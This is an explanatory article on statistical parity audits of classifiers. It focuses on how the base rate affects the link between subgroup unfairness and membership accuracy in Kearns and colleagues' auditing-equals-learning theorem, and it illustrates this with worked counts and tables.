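# The base-rate condition in statistical parity audits

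## What a statistical parity audit measures, and what "base rate" means

A statistical parity audit tests whether an automated decision system accepts members of some group at a different rate from people in general. Such a system, usually called a classifier, takes facts about a person and returns one of two decisions, such as approving or refusing a loan. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, holds when the acceptance rate is the same in every group.

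With two or three groups, the audit only requires counting. When groups are defined by combinations of many attributes, there are too many to count one by one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed using machine learning to search for groups that the classifier treats differently. If a rule based on race, sex and age predicts the classifier's decisions well, the people it picks out may be such a group. The proof behind this method depends on the base rate, which is the fraction of all people whom the classifier accepts.

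### The classifier and the auditor

In the model of Kearns and colleagues, each person has protected attributes (race or sex, for example), other features, and a true label, such as whether a borrower repays. The classifier may use all the features. The auditor sees the protected attributes and the classifier's decisions for a random sample of people. The auditor may also see the true labels, but statistical parity doesn't use them. The auditor doesn't see the other features and may not know they exist, for example if a credit scoring company bought them from a data broker.

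An outsider can run a statistical parity audit without access to the model or a theory of who deserves a loan. People disagree about whether that is a strength. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, describe an opposing principle, inframarginality, under which unequal acceptance can be legitimate if groups differ in merit or risk. They reply that such differences often come from poverty, racism and other structural disadvantages, and argue that parity is usually the right goal if potential does not differ much between groups. The disagreement is about where the differences come from, which an auditor cannot determine from acceptance rates alone.

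### Why single attributes are not enough

Kearns and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with an imaginary population in which race and gender are independent and each splits the population in half. The classifier accepts black men and white women and nobody else. Its acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
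| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every black woman and every white man even though an auditor finds no difference between men and women, or between black people and white people. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can arise by accident or by design.

The problem arose earlier in law, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, where five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, recounts evidence that General Motors hired no Black women before 1964 and that all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff by seniority. The trial court would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", as quoted in the appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). *Distribution-Specific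 Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) presents the case alongside a table in which 50 Black men and 50 white women are hired, but no Black women or white men. The table's figures are invented and reproduce the toy example, while the company's actual record was messier.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses "marginal fairness" for equal treatment on single attributes and "intersectional fairness" for equal treatment on their combinations, such as white women older than 60. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes give 2^18, or about 262,000, groups if each group is defined by having some subset of the attributes. A moderately large sample is enough to estimate the acceptance rates of all these groups at once, so the limiting factor is computing time.

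The auditor chooses a class of groups in advance. Demanding parity for every possible group would be pointless, because the people a classifier rejects are themselves a group, with an acceptance rate of zero. Two common choices are conjunctions, such as "black and female", and halfspaces, where a person belongs to the group if a weighted sum of their attributes exceeds a threshold. A clean result applies only to groups in the chosen class.

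### Group size times deviation

Write b for the base rate, the share of the whole population that the classifier accepts, and a for the group size, the share of the population that belongs to the group. The deviation is the group's acceptance rate minus b. The unfairness u of the classifier toward the group is then

u = a × |acceptance rate in the group − b|.

Kearns and colleagues call a classifier fair if the unfairness u is at most the tolerance γ for every group in the class.

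In the toy example, black women make up a quarter of the population. Their acceptance rate is 0 and the base rate is 0.5, so the unfairness u is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Out of 1,000 people, 250 are black women. Parity would give them 125 acceptances, but they get none, and u is that shortfall as a share of all 1,000 people. For women as a whole, u is zero because their acceptance rate equals the base rate.

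Some papers, such as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), compare a group with everyone outside it instead of with the whole population. According to that paper, the choice typically makes little difference, especially for small groups. It does matter for large groups, because the deviation equals (1 − a) times the gap between the group and everyone else, where a is the group's share of the population. For a group that is half the population, the gap is therefore twice the deviation. The same identity gives u = a(1 − a) × gap, so u can never exceed 0.25, and a group and its complement always have the same unfairness. A tolerance of 0.05 is therefore looser than it sounds, since it is a fifth of the possible range.

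The audit multiplies by group size because an acceptance rate estimated from a dozen people is mostly noise. Hsu and colleagues call the weighting "a concession" to this problem. In their first version, Kearns and colleagues used two separate limits, one on how small a group the auditor may ignore and one on how far the rate in any other group may deviate. The product combines the two. Their bound on the sampling error of a group's acceptance rate grows in proportion to 1/a, and multiplying by a cancels that factor, so one sample measures u about equally well for large and small groups.

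Ferrara and colleagues quantify how little evidence a small group can provide. At the usual 5% significance level, when a classifier rejects half the population, a group of ten provides evidence of a disadvantage only if at least nine of its members are rejected. When the classifier rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members to provide such evidence, and at that size all of them must be rejected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) likewise describes how the uncertainty of each estimate outgrows the disparity itself as groups get smaller.

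The weighting can hide unequal treatment of a small group. Foulds and colleagues show this with a minority whose acceptance rate is 0.1 while the majority's is 0.8. If the minority is half the population, u is 0.175. At a tenth of the population u falls to 0.063, and at a hundredth to 0.007, which passes an audit with a tolerance of 0.01, although the acceptance rates have not changed. On census data they found that measured unfairness tends to rise with group size, so a small minority will rarely determine the audit's result. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, likewise warn that the measure may fail to protect small groups even when their treatment is very unequal.

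Sampling noise answers only part of this objection, because the weight depends on a group's share of the population, not on how many of its members are in the sample. In a sample of a million people, a 1% minority has 10,000 members, and the auditor can estimate their acceptance rate to within a percentage point. The weight still shrinks a gap of 0.7 to an unfairness of 0.007. With that much data, giving small groups less weight is a choice about whom the audit protects. Foulds and colleagues prefer to limit the ratio between the groups' rates, whatever the groups' sizes, and Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a significance test that adapts to the number of members. The audits whose proof depends on the base rate use the weighted measure.

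### What the auditor must output

An auditing algorithm either declares the classifier fair or returns a group whose unfairness exceeds the tolerance, called a certificate of unfairness. Anyone with the data can check a certificate by counting the group's members and how many of them the classifier accepted. A declaration of fairness can't be checked this quickly, because it is a claim about every group in the class.

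The formal definition allows some slack by using two tolerances, γ and γ′, where γ′ is no larger than γ. Whenever some group has unfairness above γ, the algorithm must, with high probability, output a group with unfairness above γ′. If γ is 0.05, γ′ is 0.02, and the worst group has an unfairness of 0.03, the algorithm can correctly either name that group or pass the classifier. The algorithm's running time must also grow at most polynomially as the tolerances shrink, which rules out trying hundreds of thousands of groups one at a time.

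Hsu and colleagues also define a weaker task, non-constructive auditing, in which the algorithm only has to report that a mistreated group exists. That might be enough for a regulator, but a company that wants to repair its classifier or a plaintiff who wants to sue needs to know which group it is.

### Four quantities called a base rate

In the fairness literature, "base rate" refers to at least four different numbers, and Kearns and colleagues alone use it for three. Their "SP base rate" is the acceptance rate b. Their "FP-base rate" is the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative true label whom the classifier accepts. When they report a subgroup whose false positive rate is 0.26 above "the base rate", a 61% increase, they mean the FP-base rate, which must have been about 0.43. In their experiments on crime in US communities, "the 30% or 0.3 baserate" is the error from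 guessing the same label for every community.

The fourth meaning is the share of people whose true label is positive, whatever the classifier decides. The name for it here is the outcome rate. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, define "base rate" this way within each protected group. Their "base rate condition" is the requirement that outcome rates be equal across groups. (Their "certificate" is also something else, an upper bound on a model's loss.)

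The four quantities can differ widely. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 would repay and 300 would not. Its classifier approves 560 of the 700 who would repay and 60 of the 300 who would not.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (the base rate b) | 620 of 1,000 | 0.62 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 300 | 0.20 |
| Outcome rate | 700 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
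| Error of guessing that everyone repays | 300 of 1,000 | 0.30 |

From here on, "base rate" means only the acceptance rate. The condition that b is one half is independent of the condition in Kang and colleagues. A lender could approve half of all applicants while repayment differs sharply between groups, or approve a tenth of them while repayment is the same across groups.

### Two kinds of accuracy

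"Accuracy" also needs a careful definition. Outcome accuracy is how often the classifier's decision agrees with the true label. The lender above has an outcome accuracy of 0.80 because it correctly approves 560 applicants and correctly refuses 240. Developers usually advertise this figure.

Membership accuracy is how often "is in the group" agrees with "was accepted". It doesn't use the true labels, and the auditor's search tries to raise it. In the race-and-gender example, "is a man" agrees with the decision for half of the population, as a coin flip would. "Is a black man" agrees for three quarters, because the black men were all accepted and the black women and white men were all rejected. "Is a black woman" agrees for only a quarter, which is just as informative because the opposite rule, "is not a black woman", agrees for three quarters.

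The same classifier could have any outcome accuracy and still have an unfairness of 0.125 toward black women. Its accuracy is 100% if the black men and white women are exactly the people who would repay, and zero if they are exactly the people who would default.

Membership accuracy also needs a benchmark, the majority accuracy, which is the score from guessing that everyone gets the more common decision. It equals the larger of b and 1 − b, which is 0.5 in the race-and-gender example and 0.62 for the lender. Kearns and colleagues equate auditing for statistical parity with learning to predict decisions from protected attributes, and their proof assumes that b = 1/2.

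## Worked counts: the same accuracy with equal and unequal treatment

Suppose a classifier decides on 500 men and 500 women, and accepts 200 of the men and none of the women.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Women | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Both | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate b is 0.2. Men have an acceptance rate of 0.4, so the unfairness u is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10, and it is the same for women. This is large, because u can't exceed 0.16 when b is 0.2. It reaches 0.16 only if a group consists of exactly the accepted people or exactly the rejected people.

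Yet sex is a poor predictor of the decisions. The rule "is a man" matches the decision for the 200 accepted men and the 500 rejected women, so its membership accuracy is 0.70. The opposite rule, "is a woman", scores 0.30. Guessing "rejected" for everyone scores 0.80. An auditor who looked only for rules that beat this guess would not flag this classifier, even though it accepts no women.

### The accuracy identity

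The 0.70 combines the effects of the sizes involved and the unequal treatment, which a short derivation can separate. Here a is the group size, and c is the group size times the signed deviation. So c is the unfairness with its sign kept, positive for a group the classifier favors and negative for one it disfavors.

If membership made no difference, the classifier would accept a share b of the group, and accepted group members would make up a share ab of the population. Their actual share, a times the group's acceptance rate, is ab + c. The other three cells follow because the row and column totals stay the same.

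| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | ab + c | a(1 − b) − c | a |
| Outside the group | (1 − a)b − c | (1 − a)(1 − b) + c | 1 − a |
| Both | b | 1 − b | 1 |

Membership agrees with the decision in two cells, "in the group and accepted" and "outside the group and rejected". Adding them gives

membership accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c.

c counts twice because the total number of acceptances is fixed, so each extra acceptance inside the group means one more rejection outside it. For the men, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.70.

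Hsu and colleagues published this identity as a lemma. They subtract the group's rate from the base rate, so their last term has the opposite sign. They prove the lemma by writing the deviation in terms of acceptances inside the group, then in terms of rejections outside it, and adding the two expressions. Kearns and colleagues expand membership accuracy in much the same way in the lemmas behind their theorem, but they use the expansion to derive inequalities.

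The first two terms are the agreement expected by chance. Two people who answer "yes" to a share a and a share b of the cases, each ignoring the other, would agree this often. (Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, subtracts the same quantity before it gives any credit.) Multiplying out and regrouping gives

chance agreement = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2).

If b is 1/2, the product is zero and chance agreement is 1/2 for a group of any size. Membership accuracy is then 1/2 + 2c, so it depends only on unequal treatment. This is why "is a black woman" scored 0.25 in the earlier race-and-gender example, where c was −0.125. At any other base rate, chance agreement depends on the group's size. If b is 0.2, for example, chance agreement is 0.8 − 0.6a, which is close to 0.8 for a tiny group, 0.5 for half the population and close to 0.2 for a group that includes nearly everyone.

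At such a base rate, ranking groups by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. A group of ten people from the population above, two of them accepted, has an acceptance rate of 20%, the same as the whole population's, so c is zero. But the rule "is one of these ten" has a membership accuracy of 0.794, compared with 0.70 for "is a man".

### Exact ties

Two groups can also have exactly the same membership accuracy when the classifier treats one of them like everyone else and rejects every member of the other. The first two rows below show this at a base rate of 0.2, and the last two show it at a base rate of 0.8, where the shared accuracy equals the majority accuracy. All counts are out of 1,000 people.

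| Base rate | Group | Acceptance rate in the group | Chance agreement | 2c | Membership accuracy | Unfairness u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 people | 20% | 0.680 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 120 people | 0% | 0.728 | −0.048 | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 | all 1,000 people | 80% | 0.800 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 800 people | 87.5% | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

In the first pair, the smaller group has higher chance agreement, but its unequal treatment brings the total back down to 0.68. Reversing the rules doesn't separate the two groups, since both reversed rules score 0.32.

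In the second pair, the classifier accepts 700 of the 800 people in the group and 100 of the 200 outside it. Using "is in the group" to predict acceptance is correct for the 700 accepted members and the 100 rejected non-members, or 800 people in total. Predicting "accepted" for everyone is also correct for 800 people. The accuracy of predicting from membership can therefore equal the base rate both when everyone has the same chance of acceptance and when members have an 87.5% chance and non-members have a 50% chance.

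A diagram from research on rule learning makes the ties easy to find. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, compared the scores that programs use to choose among candidate rules such as "if the applicant is under 30, predict acceptance". They plotted each rule as a point, with the number of negative examples it covers on the horizontal axis and the number of positive examples on the vertical axis. In an audit, the negative examples are the group's rejected members and the positive examples are its accepted members.

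Accuracy depends only on the number of accepted members minus the number of rejected members, so rules with equal accuracy lie on lines that rise at 45 degrees. In the first tie, the group of 200 has 40 accepted and 160 rejected members, a difference of −120. The group of 120 has 0 accepted and 120 rejected members, which is also a difference of −120.

Groups with equal c lie on lines whose slope is the number of accepted people in the population divided by the number of rejected people, which is 200/800, or 1/4, when b is 0.2. These lines have the same slope as the lines of equal accuracy only if the classifier accepts as many people as it rejects. At any other base rate the two sets of lines cross, so groups at different points on a line of equal accuracy have different values of c. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on accepted people and the accuracy on rejected people. Because it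 gives the two equal weight, its lines have the same slope as the lines of equal c.

### Searching by unfairness, or one size at a time

These ties matter during the search, when a learning algorithm that optimizes for accuracy has to choose among a huge number of groups. They don't matter once the auditor has a particular group, because the auditor can then count its members and acceptances, or subtract chance agreement from membership accuracy and halve the result to get c.

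One remedy is to search directly for groups with a large c. Lavrač, Flach and Zupan (1999) proposed this score for rule learning in *Rule Evaluation Measures*, long before anyone applied it to fairness, and called it weighted relative accuracy. Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač (2000), in *Predictive Performance of Weighted Relative Accuracy*, define it as the share of cases that a rule covers, times the difference between the predicted class's rate among those cases and its rate among all cases. If the rule's condition is "in the group" and the class is "accepted", this product equals c.

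Todorovski and colleagues also measured how much predictive accuracy a program loses when it searches this way. They replaced the score in an existing program, CN2, which had chosen rules by how often the predicted class was right among the covered cases. On 23 data sets, the new score produced rule sets about one-ninth the size, but the average error on unseen cases rose from 14.9% to 19.7%.

The results depended on how evenly the classes were split. On the seven data sets with nearly even classes, the new score gave significantly fewer errors on four and significantly more on one. On the six data sets where some class made up less than a fifth of the cases, it gave significantly more errors on five. One of those had 102 cases split 15 to 85 between two classes. The new rules were wrong 20% of the time on it, while always guessing the more common class would have been wrong about 15% of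 the time.

Todorovski and colleagues explain that a rule for a rare class can be wrong about most of the cases it covers and still do well relative to the class's low overall rate. "Men are accepted" is such a rule in the opening example, since it is wrong about 60% of men, yet men are accepted at twice the overall rate. The comparison between data sets supports this explanation only roughly, because the six data sets also differed in other ways. For example, the one on soybeans had 19 classes.

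Hsu and colleagues keep accuracy as the target and fix the group size instead. Among groups of the same size, chance agreement is constant, so the classifier most favors the group with the highest membership accuracy and most disfavors the group with the lowest. The auditor runs both searches at a series of sizes and keeps the group with the greatest unfairness. With n equal steps between the smallest and largest size, the spacing can make the unfairness found fall short of the maximum by at most twice the size range divided by n. For sizes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 80 steps, this shortfall is at most 0.02, plus any error from the learning algorithm.

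Their proof covers halfspaces (weighted sums with a threshold) and requires continuous features. They move the worst group's threshold until the group has exactly one of the sizes in the series. With yes-or-no attributes such as sex, a small change in the threshold may move nobody into or out of the group, or a whole block of people at once, so the argument doesn't directly apply to many attributes auditors care about.

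The learning algorithm's error must also be within a fixed amount of the best possible error. Hsu and colleagues point out that a guarantee to be within a multiple of it isn't enough. Suppose the best group containing half the population predicts decisions with an error of 0.3, as "is a man" does above. An algorithm guaranteed only to have at most twice the best error may return any group with an error up to 0.6. That includes a group of the same size with no unfairness at all, which has an error of 0.5.

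### When a group beats majority accuracy

Majority accuracy is still a natural benchmark, and there is a simple rule for when a group exceeds it. Suppose b is below 1/2, and start by guessing "rejected" for everyone, which is right for a share 1 − b of the population. Now change the guess to "accepted" for the members of one group. The change corrects the guess for every accepted member and spoils it for every rejected member. If r is the group's acceptance rate, then

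membership accuracy = (1 − b) + a(2r − 1).

The last term is positive only if r is above 1/2. The same calculation applies to the complement, the people outside the group. So when b is below 1/2, a group or its complement beats majority accuracy only if the classifier accepts more than half of that set. Men in the opening example fall short of majority accuracy because the classifier accepts only 40% of them, and women fall much further short.

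When b is above 1/2, the best blanket guess is "accepted", and guessing by group membership improves on it only if the classifier rejects more than half of the group or more than half of its complement. In the last tie above, the classifier rejects exactly half of the 200 people outside the group, so guessing by group membership only matches majority accuracy. When b is exactly 1/2, any deviation is enough, because a classifier that accepts more than half of one set must accept less than half of the other.

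The requirement is harder to meet when the classifier accepts few people. If an employer accepts 10% of applicants, predicting acceptance for a group's members and rejection for everyone else beats majority accuracy only if the employer accepts more than half of the group, over five times the overall rate. If the employer rejects an entire group, the test can detect this only when more than half of the remaining applicants are accepted, which requires the rejected group to make up more than 80% of all applicants. In general, when the overall acceptance rate b is below 1/2, the test detects a group with no acceptances only if the group's share of the population exceeds 1 − 2b.

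The test is reliable in the other direction. If b is below 1/2 and a group's accuracy exceeds majority accuracy, its acceptance rate is above 1/2 and so above b, which means the classifier treats the group unequally. If b is above 1/2, the same argument holds with acceptance and rejection swapped.

Statisticians have known for decades about a similar limitation in Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, a measure of association from 1954. Lambda compares the errors someone makes when guessing a person's category with and without knowing the person's group. The guess is always the most common category, within the group if it is known and overall if it isn't. Urasaki, Tahata and Tomizawa (2025), in *Association measures for two-way contingency tables*, explain that lambda can be zero even though the variables are related, if every group has the same most common category, and that this tends to happen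 when the categories are far from equally common. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) lists lambda among "improper" measures of dependence and notes that a value of zero doesn't imply independence.

In the opening example, lambda is zero because rejection is the more common decision for both men and women. With two groups and two decisions, lambda is above zero exactly when predicting one decision for one group and the other decision for the other group is more accurate than predicting the overall majority decision for everyone.

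Urasaki and colleagues describe a repair that Kvålseth proposed in 2018. In the example, the classifier rejects 60% of men and 100% of women. The average of these rates, weighted by group size, is 80%. This average always equals the overall rejection rate, so comparing the two cannot detect a gap between the groups. Kvålseth's measure squares the rates before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives 82.5%. Because squaring gives extra weight to the higher rate, the result exceeds the ordinary average whenever the two rates differ. The repaired measure is about 0.12 for the example, while lambda is zero. With only two possible decisions, the repaired measure is zero only if the decision is independent of the group.

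### How much unfairness majority accuracy can miss

Two classifiers can have the same base rate and the same unfairness, u, even though only one exceeds the benchmark. Suppose the first accepts 180 of 300 men and 20 of 700 women. Its base rate is 0.2, its acceptance rate for men is 60%, and u is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. "Is a man" has a membership accuracy of 0.86, above the benchmark of 0.80. The second accepts 200 of 400 men and none of 600 women. Its base rate is also 0.2 and u is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, but "is a man" has a membership accuracy of exactly 0.80.

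The second classifier has the largest unfairness that the benchmark can miss at its base rate. When b is below 1/2, the benchmark can miss a favored group only if the group's acceptance rate is at most 1/2. The group's unfairness is greatest when that rate is exactly 1/2 and the group contains all the accepted people, which makes its size 2b. A smaller group at that rate has less weight, and a larger group that contains all the accepted people has a rate closer to b. The largest unfairness the benchmark can miss is therefore 2b × (1/2 − b), or b(1 − 2b). For a base rate above 1/2, the same formula applies with 1 − b in place of b.

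| Base rate b | Largest possible unfairness, b(1 − b) | Largest unfairness without beating majority accuracy, b(1 − 2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

The missed unfairness peaks at 0.125, when the classifier accepts a quarter of the population, and falls to zero only at a base rate of one half. With a tolerance of 0.05, a group can fail the audit without beating majority accuracy at any base rate between about 0.06 and 0.44, or between 0.56 and 0.94. At very low base rates the missed amount is small, but it is nearly all the unfairness possible there.

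## The theorem that equates auditing with learning, and why it assumes a base rate of one half

When a classifier accepts exactly half of the population, a group's membership accuracy is 1/2 + 2c, where c is the group's signed unfairness. The group that best predicts acceptance is therefore also the group the classifier favors most. Kearns and colleagues relied on this link to prove that, at a base rate of one half, any algorithm that solves a certain standard learning problem can also audit for statistical parity, and vice versa.

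The proof has two lemmas. The first derives accuracy from unfairness and requires a base rate b of at most 1/2. The second derives unfairness from accuracy and requires b to be at least 1/2, so both lemmas apply only when b = 1/2.

### Weak agnostic learning

The learning problem is weak agnostic learning. A learner receives a sample of people, with their protected attributes and the classifier's decisions, and looks for a rule in a fixed class that predicts the decisions. "Agnostic" means the learner assumes nothing about how the decisions arise, so the class may contain no rule that predicts them well. "Weak" means the learner only has to predict somewhat better than a coin flip.

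The definition of learning uses two margins, s and t, where t is no larger than s. If some rule in the class has an accuracy of at least 1/2 + s, the learner must, with high probability, return a rule from the class with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + t. Its running time may grow only polynomially as t shrinks. For example, suppose s is 0.05 and t is 0.02. If the best rule is right 55% of the time, the learner must find one that is right at least 52% of the time. If the best rule is right only 54% of the time, the learner may return anything. The definition of auditing has the same form, with the tolerances γ and γ′ in place of s and t.

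Kearns and colleagues require the learner to return a rule from the class, but *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner return any function with values between −1 and 1. Such a function may predict the decisions well without corresponding to any group the auditor set out to examine, so it can't serve directly as a certificate of unfairness.

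The benchmark in the definition is a coin flip, however rare acceptance is. Recent papers often state the definition in terms of correlation, the average product of prediction and label when both are coded as +1 or −1. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) points out that for yes-or-no rules this correlation equals one minus twice the error. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) notes that random guessing scores zero on average, and that definitions in this area are not uniform.

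The correlation in statistics textbooks is different, because it subtracts the averages first. Without that step, a constant guess can get a high score. If the base rate is 0.2, guessing "rejected" for everyone has a correlation of 0.6 with the decisions. For a group of size a, the accuracy identity from the worked counts becomes

correlation = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) + 4c.

Like chance agreement, the first term has nothing to do with unequal treatment, and it is zero for every group if b is 1/2.

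### From unfairness to accuracy

The first lemma, Lemma 3.3 in the paper, applies when b is at most 1/2. If a group has unfairness u, either the group or its complement has membership accuracy of at least b + u.

Suppose first that the classifier favors the group and accepts its members at a rate of b + d, so that u = ad. Since members do better than the population as a whole, non-members do worse, and the classifier rejects more than a share 1 − b of them. Membership accuracy counts accepted members and rejected non-members, so it exceeds

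a(b + d) + (1 − a)(1 − b) = b + u + (1 − a)(1 − 2b).

The last term is zero or positive when b is at most 1/2, so the accuracy is at least b + u.

If the classifier disfavors the group, the proof uses the complement and predicts acceptance for everyone outside the group. The classifier accepts non-members at a rate above b and rejects members at a rate of 1 − b + d. The accuracy of the complement therefore exceeds

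(1 − a)b + a(1 − b + d) = b + u + a(1 − 2b),

and the last term is again zero or positive.

Kearns and colleagues assume that the class contains the complement of every group in it, because the proof may need that complement. The class of conjunctions doesn't satisfy this assumption, since the complement of "black and female" is "not both black and female", which isn't a conjunction. The assumption is only a minor restriction, because a learner can swap the labels "accepted" and "rejected" and search the original class a second time.

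When b is above 1/2, the factor 1 − 2b is negative and the lemma can fail. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of one half of the population and 70% of the other half. The base rate is 0.8 and the unfairness is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the lemma would imply an accuracy of 0.85. Out of 1,000 people, membership in the favored half matches the decision for 450 accepted members and 150 rejected non-members, so its accuracy is only 0.60. The complement has an accuracy of 0.40.

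The group beats a coin flip in this example, but not in every case. Suppose the classifier accepts all 300 members of one group and 500 of the other 700 people. The base rate is again 0.8 and the unfairness is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Membership agrees with the decision for the 300 accepted members and the 200 rejected non-members, so the group and its complement each have an accuracy of exactly 0.50. If the class contained only these two rules, a weak agnostic learner would find none that beats a coin flip, even though the classifier accepts everyone in the group and only 71% of everyone else.

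### From accuracy to unfairness

The second lemma, Lemma 3.4, applies when b is at least 1/2. If a group's membership accuracy is at least b + t, then the unfairness toward the group or its complement is at least t/2. (The two always have the same unfairness, so the bound holds for both.)

Let r be the acceptance rate inside the group and q the rejection rate outside it. Membership accuracy is ar + (1 − a)q. Subtracting b from both rates gives

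accuracy − b = a(r − b) + (1 − a)(q − b).

If the left side is at least t, at least one of the two terms on the right must be at least t/2. If the first term is that large, the classifier favors the group, and the unfairness is at least t/2.

If it is the second term, the proof uses the people outside the group. Their acceptance rate is 1 − q, which is below the base rate by b − (1 − q) = q − (1 − b). Since 1 − b is no larger than b, this shortfall is at least q − b. The classifier therefore disfavors the people outside the group, with an unfairness of at least t/2.

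This bound comes from the 2018 revision of the paper. The first version, from November 2017, showed separately that size and deviation are each at least t, which guarantees an unfairness of only t². For a rule with an accuracy of 0.60 at a base rate of one half, the revised lemma guarantees an unfairness of at least 0.05, and the original only 0.01.

When b is below 1/2, the last step of the proof fails. If the base rate is 0.2, guessing "rejected" for everyone has an accuracy of 0.80, or b + 0.6. The lemma would imply an unfairness of 0.3, although no group can have more than 0.16 at this base rate. The group in this rule is empty, so its unfairness is zero. The proof takes the shortfall of the people outside the group to be q − b, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here, but their actual shortfall is zero.

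Banning empty groups wouldn't help. In the worked counts, a group of ten people with the same acceptance rate as everyone else had a membership accuracy of 0.794. A learner that returned this group would have met its accuracy requirement, since 0.794 is far above 0.5, but the group would not have shown the auditor any disparity.

### What the theorem gives at one half

At b = 1/2, the two lemmas together let a weak agnostic learner serve as an auditor. Suppose the learner has margins 0.05 and 0.02, and some group has an unfairness of 0.05. By the first lemma, some rule has an accuracy of at least 0.55, so the learner must return a rule with an accuracy of at least 0.52. By the second lemma, the group corresponding to the returned rule has an unfairness of at least 0.01. The resulting auditor has tolerances of about 0.05 and 0.01.

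The other half of the theorem starts from an auditing algorithm. If some rule predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + s, the group it picks out has unfairness of at least s/2. An auditor sensitive enough to detect that much unfairness returns some group with unfairness above γ′, and this group or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ′.

The identity shows that these constants are looser than necessary. At b = 1/2, an unfairness of u gives an accuracy of exactly 1/2 + 2u, while the first lemma guarantees only 1/2 + u. In the race-and-gender example, the group of black men has an unfairness of 0.125, so the lemma guarantees an accuracy of 0.625, but the actual accuracy is 0.75.

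The proof misses the u contributed by people outside the group because it uses only the fact that their acceptance rate is below b, not how far below. The second lemma is already exact at a base rate of one half, because it turns an accuracy of 1/2 + 2u back into an unfairness of u.

The lost factor of two affects the tolerance an auditor can promise. By the published lemmas, a learner that needs a rule with accuracy 0.55 can support an audit with a tolerance of 0.05. The same learner supports a tolerance of 0.025 under the identity, because a group with that much unfairness already has an accuracy of 0.55.

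Kearns and colleagues extend the theorem to false positive rates by applying it only to people whose true label is negative. The condition then requires the classifier to accept exactly half of those people, rather than half of everyone. A lender who approves half of all applicants but only 20% of those who would default meets the condition for statistical parity but not for false positives.

### Why the two ranges meet only at one half

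Swapping the words "accepted" and "rejected" turns a base rate of b into 1 − b without changing any group's unfairness. This gives each lemma a mirror image on the other side of one half. With the missing factor restored, the results for any base rate are:

- If a group has unfairness u, the group or its complement has an accuracy of at least 2u plus the smaller of b and 1 − b.
- If a rule's accuracy is at least t plus the larger of b and 1 − b, its group has an unfairness of at least t/2.

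The majority accuracy is the larger of b and 1 − b. At a base rate of 0.4, the two benchmarks are 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.2 they are 0.2 and 0.8, so an accuracy of 0.7 may come with large unfairness or none. The gap between the benchmarks is |1 − 2b|, which is zero only when b = 1/2.

A special case of a result by Casacuberta and colleagues fits the second statement. They study predictors that assign each person a probability of an outcome. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people assigned a probability of 70% have the outcome. It is multiaccurate if its average prediction within each group matches the group's average outcome. They show that if a predictor satisfies both conditions, rounding its predictions to yes or no gives a rule at least as accurate as any in the class.

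If we treat the classifier's decisions as the outcomes, a constant predictor that assigns everyone the overall acceptance rate, b, is calibrated. It is multiaccurate exactly when every group in the class has acceptance rate b, which is perfect statistical parity. Rounding b to yes or no gives the majority guess. So under perfect parity, membership in any of these groups can't predict the decisions more accurately than the majority guess, which agrees with the worked counts.

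### Base rates close to one half

Real classifiers rarely accept exactly half of all people. In Remark 3.5 of their first version, Kearns and colleagues state that the condition can be relaxed to a small interval around one half, and they prove this in an appendix. Suppose b lies within ε of 1/2. If a group has a size of at least α and a deviation above β, the group or its complement has an accuracy of at least

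1/2 + αβ − 3ε.

Conversely, a rule with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + t gives a group whose size and deviation are both at least t − 3ε.

The identity gives better bounds. Chance agreement is 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2). Since a lies between 0 and 1, chance agreement differs from 1/2 by at most ε. An unfairness of u therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 1/2 + 2u − ε for the group or its complement. Conversely, if a rule has an accuracy of 1/2 + t, at most ε of the margin t comes from chance agreement and the rest is 2c, so the unfairness is at least (t − ε)/2.

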